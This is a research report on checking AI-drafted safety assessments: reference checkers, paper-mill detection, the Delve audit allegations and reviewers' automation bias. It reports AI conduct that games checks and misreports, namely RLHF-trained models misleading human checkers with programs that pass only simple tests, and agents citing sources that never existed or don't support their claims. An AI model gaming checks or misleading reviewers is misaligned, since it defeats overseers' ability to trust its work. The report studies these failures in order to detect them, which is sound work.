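Since 3% of the references on the list are fabricated, HalRef's flags were no better than picking references at random. Its developer designed it for papers in the format used by one group of conferences, so it may do better on those papers.

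A flag from RefChecker nearly doubles the odds that a reference is fabricated (the likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.51, or about 1.9). The absence of a flag is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.06 (0.03 / 0.49). It lowers the chance that a reference on this list is fabricated from 3.3% to about 0.2%. The tool is therefore most useful for deciding which references to skip. At five minutes per reference, checking the 31 flagged ones by hand would take a little over two and a half hours, compared with five hours for the whole list.

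These rates are rough because the test was small. RefChecker missed one of the 33 bad references, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%. Of those 33, 26 came from a single document. Some were real works with a wrong title, author or DOI, so the miss rate for entirely invented references may be different. RefChecker reports warnings separately from suspected hallucinations, and a user who ignored the warnings might get fewer false alarms.

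Other tools did better in a larger test, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which compared checkers on 2,526 references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory alone, caught 92% of the bad references in one part of the set and flagged 16% of the good ones. At those rates, it would flag 11 references on the list of 60, and about one in six of those flags would be right. Models that could look references up in databases caught more bad references but also flagged over 40% of the good ones. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from at least one database.

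Kim and colleagues had better results with a two-stage system, in which a program with fixed rules decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the system caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the good ones. At those rates, it would flag about four references on the list of 60, and half of those flags would be correct. They developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit. Still, the results suggest that a tool should flag a reference only if several databases lack it or its details contradict the record.

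### Does the source support the claim?

To check whether a source supports a text, the reviewer or a program splits the text into separate claims, finds the passage in the source that is relevant to each one, and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

Suppose the report on the battery warehouse says, "Research shows that sprinklers of this type contain lithium battery fires, and ours passed their annual test in May," and cites a journal article. The sentence makes three claims: this type of sprinkler contains such fires, the warehouse has this type, and the system passed a test in May. The article can support only the first. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) identifies this as a common problem for automatic checkers, which often compare a whole sentence with a source meant to cover only part of it. It proposes restating the claim in a simpler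 form before looking for evidence.

The reviewer then finds the relevant passage, which describes fires in batteries stacked three metres high. If the warehouse also stacks its batteries three metres high, the article supports the claim. If the stacks are eight metres high, the passage doesn't address the claim. If another passage reports that fires spread to the next bay when stacks were eight metres high, the article contradicts it. All three verdicts depend on how high the warehouse stacks its batteries, which the reviewer can't learn from the article.

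A source on the right subject can easily be mistaken for one that supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a real calculus textbook, and the link works, but the textbook contradicts the claim by defining the series as an infinite sum.

AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, make this kind of error fairly often. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that the cited sources did not support 10–20% of the claims in agents' financial reports. One report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited the regulator's page on the case, which gives the date as 3 November. Another report correctly stated that the software company Synopsys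 was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a web page that had apparently never existed. Checking whether a reference exists therefore doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

At a rate of 10–20%, a report with 40 cited claims would contain four to eight that their sources don't support. If 1% of its references were fabricated, it would probably contain no fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues also think that real sources are cited for claims they don't make more often than sources are invented, and say that there is no reliable way yet to detect these miscitations. People made such errors long before language models. CIDRAP quotes the Lancet team as saying that about one in four references in medical journals contains some kind of error, though many of these are slips in a name or date.

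Even a source that supports a claim may be wrong. A manufacturer may claim in a brochure that its sprinklers contain battery fires, and a report that repeats the claim will pass both checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no test that follows the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. For now, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the source is reliable.

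### Evidence that no database holds

The decisive claims in a safety assessment often depend on private records, such as inspection reports, maintenance logs and test results. A checker that searches Crossref for a sprinkler test certificate will find nothing whether or not the test took place, so a "not found" result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about policy memos and clinical notes, which have no equivalent of a citation index. Many decisive claims cite no source, and a reference checker will skip them.

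The reviewer has to ask for the record itself and check that it is the right one. The closest evidence on how this can go wrong comes from AI agents that ran experiments and wrote papers about them. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from these papers by hand against the agents' files. They found that the agents had seldom made up a number from nothing. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run.

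A reviewer who only searched the files for each number would therefore miss most of the errors. In this sample, that search would have passed 87–95% of the numbers taken from the wrong place. The same could easily happen with the warehouse, where the report gives a pressure of 8 bar and the search might find "8 bar" only in the design specification or in a test of the building next door.

A program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files to establish which run the number came from. The program certified 85 claims, and the human checkers agreed with 78 of them (92%). But it certified fewer than a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the others turned out to be traceable too. Like a missing database record, a failure to verify a claim is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't necessarily mean the claim is false.

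The agents were working on scientific problems, and the sample came from only 18 papers, so the figure of four in five may not apply to safety assessments. The distinction probably does, because a folder of inspection records also contains many similar numbers for different places and dates. The reviewer should ask which sprinkler main a measurement describes, who took it and when, and check the record for those details. A model can also invent a certificate, so for a decisive claim it is worth asking the contractor to confirm the test.

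The author of an assessment can make its sources much quicker to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, in a way that also shows any contradictions. In a safety assessment, the link might lead to the line of a test log that records a pressure reading. If the report only lists 60 documents at the end, the reviewer has to work out which of them, if any, contains that reading.

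### Why a clean reference list proves little

A model that can't search has to recall its references from memory, and it often gets them wrong. If it invents 35% of them, about the rate for the 2026 models in Topaz and colleagues' test, the chance that all 20 references in a list are real is about 1 in 5,500 (0.65²⁰). A list with no invented references from such a model would therefore be good evidence that somebody had looked up the sources and replaced the bad ones.

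Search makes this much easier but doesn't remove the problem by itself. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten search-enabled models and research agents, most of them from 2025, and found that 3–13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. To distinguish these from pages that had gone offline, the researchers looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. Citing more pages was not a sign of care, since Google's research agent gave the most addresses, about 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones.

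The team then gave three models an 83-line program for checking links. The share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. If each link has a 1% chance of being dead, a list of 20 will have no dead links 82% of the time. A model that has searched for 20 plausible papers is then almost as likely to produce such a list as an engineer who has read them. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of scanning a conference paper's references at about four cents.

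Sources that exist and support the claims they're cited for can still be filler. An article on how lithium cells overheat may be real and correctly summarised, but it can't show whether the sprinklers in this warehouse work. A report on a warehouse with broken sprinklers could cite the same 60 sources, and all of them could pass both checks.

A fabricated reference proves that nobody read the source before citing it. The reviewer should find out whether any claim depended on it and, if so, what other evidence supports that claim. Even if no claim depended on it, as seems to have been true of some references in Deloitte's Australian report, the reviewer has a reason to check the author's other sources more closely.

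## Which methods for detecting paper mills carry over?

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fake or worthless research papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Journals have been trying to detect these papers since the 2010s. Their experience applies to safety assessments because a mill, like an AI writing an ungrounded assessment, writes convincing documents without doing the work they describe. Methods that check facts or compare the findings of many documents carry over better than methods that look for odd or repeated wording, which a language model can easily remove.

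### Odd phrases and wrong gene sequences

Some mills copied existing papers and ran them through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks. The software also replaced technical terms, so "random forest", a machine learning method, could become "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac and colleagues described the problem in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They found such wording mainly in computer science, and their first searches suggested that major databases contained several thousand affected papers. Readers had apparently not noticed, since none of the 1,078 papers the researchers checked had a comment on PubPeer, a website where people report problems in published research.

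Cabanac's team also built the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches the literature for known tortured phrases. A person then checks each paper it flags, because a paper may contain the phrases for a good reason. For example, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many of them in discussing the problem that the screener will probably flag it.

A tortured phrase, such as a strange synonym for "random forest", is strong evidence that software reworded the text and that no expert read the result. But current language models use the standard terms, so a reviewer who searches an AI-drafted hazard analysis for tortured phrases will probably find none, whether or not the analysis is grounded.

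Jennifer Byrne and Cyril Labbé developed a check that doesn't depend on a paper's wording. Cancer papers often print the short genetic sequences used in the experiments and name the gene that each one is supposed to target. A program can compare each sequence with a database to find which gene it matches. If a sequence supposedly used to switch off one gene matches a different gene, the experiment can't have worked as described. Honest laboratories make this mistake too, so a wrong sequence shows that the paper has a problem but doesn't prove that it came from a mill.

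Checking identifiers against records carries over well. Safety assessments contain valve numbers, part numbers, certificate numbers and the names of functions in computer code, all of which a program can look up. If a worksheet for a chemical plant lists valve V-212 as a safeguard and the plant's drawings show no such valve, the reviewer has found a serious error without judging the prose. The check can't catch filler that names nothing specific. It also can't catch an assessment in which a model has copied every valve number correctly from the drawings but is wrong about what the valves do.

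### Recipes and networks

Suchak and colleagues (2025) studied papers based on NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health. Many of the papers followed the same formula of choosing one factor and one disease and reporting that the two were associated. A single paper of this kind can look sound. But if researchers test 100 unrelated factors against a disease at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear associated with it by chance. Someone who reads only one of the resulting papers doesn't know about the other tests.

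The lesson for safety assessments is to read several from the same source together. One report that rates a warehouse's fire risk as "moderate" may be right. But if the same consultant has given 40 very different warehouses that rating for the same reasons, the rating probably didn't depend on the warehouse.

Richardson and colleagues (2025) looked for suspicious networks of people, including journal editors whose accepted papers were later retracted far more often than chance would explain. Safety assessments are harder to study this way because nobody retracts them, and the accidents that would expose a bad one are rare. But an outsider can often find out how many reports a firm signs. If a firm with five examiners signs 1,000 reports a year, each examiner has little more than one working day per report. That limits how much examining anyone can have done, though it doesn't prove the reports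 are bad.

### A classifier that learned from retractions

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest screen for paper mills in cancer research. The screen used a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort documents into groups, trained only on titles and abstracts. The classifier scores each sentence for its resemblance to paper mill text, then averages the scores.

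The labels came from the Retraction Watch database, which records why journals withdraw papers. Its staff had applied a "paper mill" tag to 5,657 retracted papers, of which 2,202 were usable cancer papers. They based the tag on their interpretation of each publisher's notice, so the strength of the evidence varies. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,202 papers that were probably genuine. About a third came from Nordic institutions, a third from four leading journals and 28% from highly cited Taiwanese research. Only 5% came from Chinese institutions, all published in those four journals.

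On 551 papers not used in its training, the classifier caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. In a second test, on about 6,200 papers, it again caught 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The mill papers in that test came from lists by volunteers who look for manipulated images.

Scancar and colleagues then screened 2.6 million cancer papers and flagged 9.87% of them. They calculate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flags are wrong. An earlier estimate of the share of mill papers in biology and medicine as a whole was 3%. If the share in cancer research were the same, about 60% of the flags would be wrong.

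Even these figures depend on how the classifier treats ordinary papers, which the tests barely covered. The tests showed that it can distinguish a mill paper from one in a leading journal or from a Nordic university, but they didn't measure how often it flags an honest but unremarkable paper from a Chinese hospital. It flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones. A real difference in paper mill activity or a bias against a style of writing could contribute to that gap.

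The mill papers that the classifier missed are not evidence against bias, although Scancar and colleagues find some reassurance in them. Of these missed papers, 90% had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But half of the test papers were controls, and probably few of those had a first author in China. If the share among the controls was 5%, as in training, then about 89% of the mill papers in the tests had a first author in China, and a classifier that missed mill papers at random would produce nearly the same 90%.

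Better support comes from 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. The classifier flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those errors. Subject matter may explain part of the overlap, since such papers cluster in the kinds of laboratory research that the classifier flags most often.

A similar classifier for safety assessments would need hundreds of examples that had been investigated and found to be ungrounded. No such collection appears to exist. A classifier also learns the templates in its training data and may miss new ones. The number of flagged cancer papers stopped rising after 2022, and Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may have changed their templates once generative AI became available, though they also suggest publishers' countermeasures and delays in indexing recent papers as explanations.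 Three journals now run the classifier on submissions, but people make the decisions. The journals don't tell authors about a flag because mills might learn to avoid the classifier.

### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up, of producing fake security audits. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain a SOC 2 report, for which a licensed accountant examines a company's security measures ("controls") and states whether they work. Companies show the report to customers who are deciding whether to trust them with data. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) described its members as users from several of Delve's clients. They had used a leaked spreadsheet to obtain 494 SOC 2 reports, most or all of which were drafts.

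The best-known figure, that 493 of the 494 reports contained the same text, comes from DeepDelver's search for one sentence about security software. DeepDelver also found an ungrammatical sentence in 492 reports and a nearly meaningless one in 493. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, says that 493 reports were found to be "nearly identical", which is a stronger claim than the search supports.

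A shared sentence is weak evidence. Delve argued in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that overlap is normal because most clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on the same standards. This objection is reasonable, since two companies with the same auditor and cloud provider should have similar lists of controls, and rewriting the list for each client would only introduce mistakes.

But the objection doesn't explain why the results were the same. Of the leaked reports, 259 were "Type II", meaning the auditor has to test how the controls worked over a period, three months for these clients. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the client had no security incidents, made no significant changes to key people's roles and lost no customers. Even if 95% of such companies keep every customer in a given three months, the chance that 259 unrelated companies all do so is less than one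 in 500,000.

Other details point the same way:

- Next to the control on insurance against cyberattacks, all 259 reports gave a conclusion about cyber incidents, which doesn't answer whether the client had insurance.
- Some clients had not yet supplied a description of their company or a signature, but their drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion.
- Rows of the spreadsheet filled with random typing, such as "sdf", had also produced reports.
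- One client had replaced the standard description of its systems with a detailed one of its own. Its tests and conclusions were still the same as everyone else's.

The last report would have looked the best researched of the 494 to anyone who read it alone. Comparing it with other reports suggests that its conclusions had nothing to do with its description.

Delve denied issuing reports. It said it provides a draft, and independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final version, so a conclusion written in advance would be only a placeholder. But DeepDelver had already reported in its original post that the final reports it compared with their drafts differed only in the auditor's signature. An auditor could test everything at one company and find that the placeholder was correct, but it is much harder to believe that this happened at hundreds of companies.

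In a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards. He offered clients new audits and halted any automation that interacted with audit work. He also accused the group of fabricating claims and said that the data came from a cyberattack. A cyberattack would be a reason to distrust the group's motives, but it wouldn't change what the files contain. Chio noted that the allegations were still unproven in May. He runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

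### What the accountants compare

Accountants had noticed the pattern before the allegations appeared. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published that February, an experienced SOC 2 examiner said that for some providers, any five reports were the same apart from the client's logo.

In May, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, warned the reviewers in its peer review system, in which accounting firms review each other's work, that examining one SOC 2 audit is often not enough (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). If the deadlines look unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may select about five audits led by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Audits with identical risk assessments, sample sizes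 and testing procedures don't meet professional standards, because the auditor hasn't responded to each client's own risks.

Another useful comparison is the number of adverse findings. Auditors call a control that fails a test an "exception", and exceptions are common. The accounting firm CBIZ found at least one in 54.9% of the 193 reports in its 2024 benchmark study. In *7 Most Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions* (2026), the audit firm Lazarus Alliance reports them in 53 of its own 75 recent examinations (71%).

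At CBIZ's rate, the chance that five unrelated reports are all clean (have no exceptions) is about 2%, and at Lazarus Alliance's rate it is 0.2%. Five clean reports in a row are therefore enough to raise suspicion, but seldom enough to confirm it, because some auditors' clients may be unusually simple or well prepared. If 80% of a firm's clients deserved a clean report, five in a row would be clean a third of the time, and the reviewer would need about 20 clean reports before the chance fell to 1%.

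### When a model rewords every report

DeepDelver's text search worked because the reports shared identical sentences. The group described Delve's product as "practically devoid of any real AI", with templates that clients filled in and signed, though Delve disputes this. If a language model had reworded each report, the search would have found no shared sentences and the ungrammatical ones would have disappeared too, but the reports would have been no better grounded.

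Rewording usually doesn't change the findings, though. "No customers left during the period" and "The client retained its full customer base" mean the same thing. A reviewer can copy the main facts from each report into a spreadsheet, one row per report, and compare the entries in each column. The table gives examples of what to compare.

| What to compare | Innocent reason for a match | A match that needs explaining |
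|---|---|---|
| List of controls | The clients follow the same standard | None on its own |
| Risks | The clients are in the same business | A hospital and a games company have the same ten risks |
| Ratings | The sites are similar | Every site has the same rating for every risk |
| Sample sizes | The auditor has a fixed rule for groups of a given size | The auditor tested 25 staff records at a firm with 12 staff |
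| Events during the period | It was a quiet few months | None of 200 clients lost a customer |
| Adverse findings | The clients are well run | Dozens of reports contain none |

A provider that knew about this comparison could tell the model to vary the findings as well, perhaps by adding one minor exception to each report. The columns would then look normal, so the reviewer's next step is to test whether the findings vary with the systems.

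Suppose a consultancy has assessed 20 battery warehouses, ten of which have no working sprinklers, and has rated the fire risk "high" at ten of the 20. If eight of the "high" ratings went to warehouses without working sprinklers, the ratings probably reflect something real, because random ratings would do that well only about 1% of the time. If only five did, the ratings seem unrelated to the sprinklers. There could be a good reason, such as large differences in how many batteries the sites store, but the consultancy should be able to give it.

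The reviewer needs to learn about the sprinklers from a source other than the reports, such as the fire service. A model given a form marked "no sprinklers" will probably rate the risk higher, so its ratings will match the forms even if nobody visited the sites. The most informative warehouses are those where the form was wrong, because if the ratings there follow the form, nobody checked the building.

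All of these comparisons need several reports from the same source. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer may have them. A council with only one report can ask its author for a few earlier assessments with the clients' names removed.

### Why AI-text detectors answer a different question

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. People are poor at this without software. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. For documents such as academic papers and application statements, people were right 58% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some did much better, including two people who scored 97% and 99% on application statements.

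One study in the review also tested detection software, on passages resembling German academic theses. The software and the 63 university lecturers in the study did only slightly better than chance. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI passages and mistook 36% of the human ones for AI, so their verdict of "AI" had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. This is weak evidence about software, and newer detectors may do much better, especially on unedited text.

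AI-text detectors work much less well on software vulnerability reports, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey that Ding, Dong and colleagues published in August 2026. Many detectors measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. But people who write security reports also use predictable words, since they follow templates and paste in standard output from their tools. A detector may therefore flag an honest human-written report. It might also have flagged Delve's templates, which involved almost no AI, according to DeepDelver.

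Ding and colleagues' main objection is that a report's origin doesn't determine whether it is correct, which would apply even to a perfect detector. Digital signatures have the same limitation, since they can prove who submitted a report but not that the flaw it describes exists.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would help little once most authors use AI. Suppose 30% of reports are ungrounded, and language models drafted 90% of the ungrounded reports and 80% of the grounded ones. Learning that a model drafted a particular report then raises the chance that it is ungrounded from 30% to about 33%. The curl project is already in this position, since nearly every security report it receives involves AI.

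People can also use a text's origin as an excuse to ignore it. Delve's clients got the first warning about the leaked reports in an anonymous email in December 2025. In a reply that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik called the email "AI-generated" and its claims false. But he confirmed in the same reply that a document with links to draft audit reports had been publicly accessible, so the email was right about the leak whether or not a model wrote it.

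Instead of detecting AI, Ding and colleagues propose breaking each claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. For a typical memory flaw in a program, there are four:

1. An attacker's input can enter the program from outside.
2. It reaches a dangerous operation without effective checks on the way.
3. That operation can run under realistic conditions.
4. The input is too big for the memory set aside for it.

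The "Deductive Coverage Score" is the share of these conditions for which the report gives concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a record of the program running. A report with evidence for three of the four conditions scores 0.75.

The list of conditions is more useful than the score. All four conditions must hold for the flaw to exist, so a report that scores 0.75 hasn't yet shown that it does. The score also counts whether the report offers evidence, not whether that evidence is real, and a model can invent a line number as easily as a sprinkler test. A report with four invented references would score 1 until someone checked them against the code.

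## Why do expert reviewers miss it?

Some reviewers never check, like the arXiv moderators who let through most of the nonexistent references in submitted papers. But people also miss false claims when checking is their only task, because a well-argued draft gives them reasons to believe it. They overlook missing hazards because they focus on the ones the draft lists. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can insert an error and know the right answer. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on engineers reviewing a hazard analysis.

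### Longer explanations, higher trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. The researchers had recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer but didn't show it to participants.

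People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' recorded probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at judging them, with an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

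Words that conveyed real doubt did help. People gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure", and their judgments were more accurate in the subset of ratings Steyvers and colleagues selected because the wording matched the model's recorded probability.

These participants weren't experts. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model. An expert reviewer knows more, but seldom has expertise in everything an assessment covers. A fire engineer reading a paragraph on the toxicity of battery gases may have little to judge it by except the quality of its explanation.

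### Training that rewards persuasion

Training on human approval might make wrong answers harder to spot. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's work from before and after such training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it.

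| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first setting, readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They had the passage, but it was several thousand words long, too long to read closely in three minutes.

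The programmers still missed errors in the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and some of the resulting wrong programs passed every test the programmers wrote. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. A safety reviewer who always makes the same few checks could likewise miss errors in reports from a model trained on reports that passed those checks.

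However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the program that scored the answers was never given the passage. The model was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could improve its score only by sounding right. When they fixed this in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy to 72%, compared with about 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the test on human readers.

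Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary training affects a model. They are more relevant to ungrounded assessments, because a model also lacks facts but can still sound right when it has to describe a warehouse from its name for readers who will never visit it. The figures suggest that people accept a lot of such text even when they have the source in front of them.

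### Doctors who check AI drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for what it missed. The study whose task is closest to reviewing a draft report is by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of those drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

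Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so their study can't show how many mistakes doctors would have made without the drafts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, did have a comparison group. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

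That average covers all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. That gap may understate the effect on doctors who read the bad advice, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap could come from losing useful help rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that separates these two effects. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

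Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but many still do. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each suggestion was only a category. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes people even more likely to defer, but found no study that had tested this directly.

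### Studies that found little or no effect

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The few that had experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence, and all four studies without evidence of the bias also had experts doing realistic work. People may check more carefully when the result matters to them. But the doctors in the Biro and Pakistan studies were experts doing fairly realistic tasks, so expertise doesn't always prevent the bias.

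In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they correctly judged whether the percentage was above 25% but switched to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. In another 29, they switched from the wrong answer to the correct one. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger. Making their own estimate first may have made the experts harder to sway, though these figures can't show that.

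The most favourable result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In a randomised trial, AI assistance raised pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 2.5. They did worse with the AI in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they clearly adopted one of its errors.

That 0.2% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' low scores, because it is a share of all cases and their scores come only from cases where the suggestion was wrong. If an AI is wrong once in 300 cases and readers adopt 60% of its errors, they will adopt an error in 0.2% of cases. A low overall rate can therefore mean that readers resist bad advice or that they seldom get any. The rate per error matters more for safety reviewers, because the models that Lee and colleagues tested on a chemical plant got most of their scenarios wrong.

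Experts can also reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious of AI could therefore make them discard correct findings along with false ones, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

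### The competence shadow

The medical studies mostly measure whether people accept something false. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, is concerned with what people fail to think of once they have read an AI-written hazard analysis. The running example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. Siddique describes four mechanisms:

- Framing. The draft covers mechanical failures and collisions, so the engineer thinks of more failures and collisions. A resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal is neither.
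- Attention. Checking the rows of a worksheet is a finite job with visible progress, while a search for missing rows has no obvious end. Most of the engineer's effort goes into checking.
- Self-doubt. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the draft lacks may suppose that the AI knew better, and drop it.
- Time pressure. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the whole analysis.

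AI drafts may save less time than they seem to. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's replies than they would writing their own.

Siddique gives each mechanism a number for how much of the engineer's ability to find additional hazards remains: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for time pressure. Multiplied together, they come to about 0.10. If *a* is the share of hazards in the AI's draft, *h* the share an engineer would find alone, *s* the product of the four numbers and *k* the number of reviewers, the expected share found is

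a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)^k]

For one reviewer, this reduces to a + (1 − a) × s × h. Suppose there are 100 hazards, the draft lists 65, and the engineer would find 85 alone. At full ability, the engineer would find about 30 of the 35 that the draft missed. At a tenth of that ability, the engineer would find three, and the final analysis would contain 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without the draft. The table adds the mechanisms one at a time.

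| Mechanisms at work | Hazards found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 94.8 |
| Framing | 88.8 |
| Framing and attention | 72.1 |
| Framing, attention and self-doubt | 70.0 |
| All four | 68.0 |

### Testing the model

Siddique also calculates how good the draft must be for the review to do no harm, meaning that the engineer finds at least as many hazards as alone. The printed answer is 74%, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Setting the result for one reviewer equal to *h* and solving for *a* gives

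a = h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 ≈ 0.84

With a 74% draft, the reviewer would reach only 76% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.086), nine points below the engineer working alone. The printed figure would be about right if the reviewer kept half of their usual ability, but Siddique assumes they keep only a tenth. The mistake makes AI drafts seem safer than they are under the model, because a reviewer who adds almost nothing can match their own unaided work only if the draft is already nearly as good.

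The paper's main comparison also uses different numbers of human analysts. It compares the 68%, which assumes one analyst, with 88% for an arrangement in which three analysts and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. With one analyst in each arrangement, the formulas give 68% and 84%, and with three in each they give 73% and 88%. The gap is therefore 15 or 16 points, not 20.

Even the 84% can't be right, because an engineer who finds 85% alone can't find less after adding the AI's list. The formula subtracts 12 points for blind spots that people and the AI share, but the engineer's 85% already excludes everything the engineer misses. Correcting this would favour separate work.

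A more basic weakness is that nobody has measured the four numbers in safety engineering. Siddique acknowledges this, calls them illustrative and asks for experiments. With a 65% draft, reviewers must keep 67% of their usual ability to find what the draft missed to do as well as they would without it. The draft would therefore still do harm if they kept far more than the assumed 10%, as long as they kept less than 67%. If they kept 80%, starting from the draft would help.

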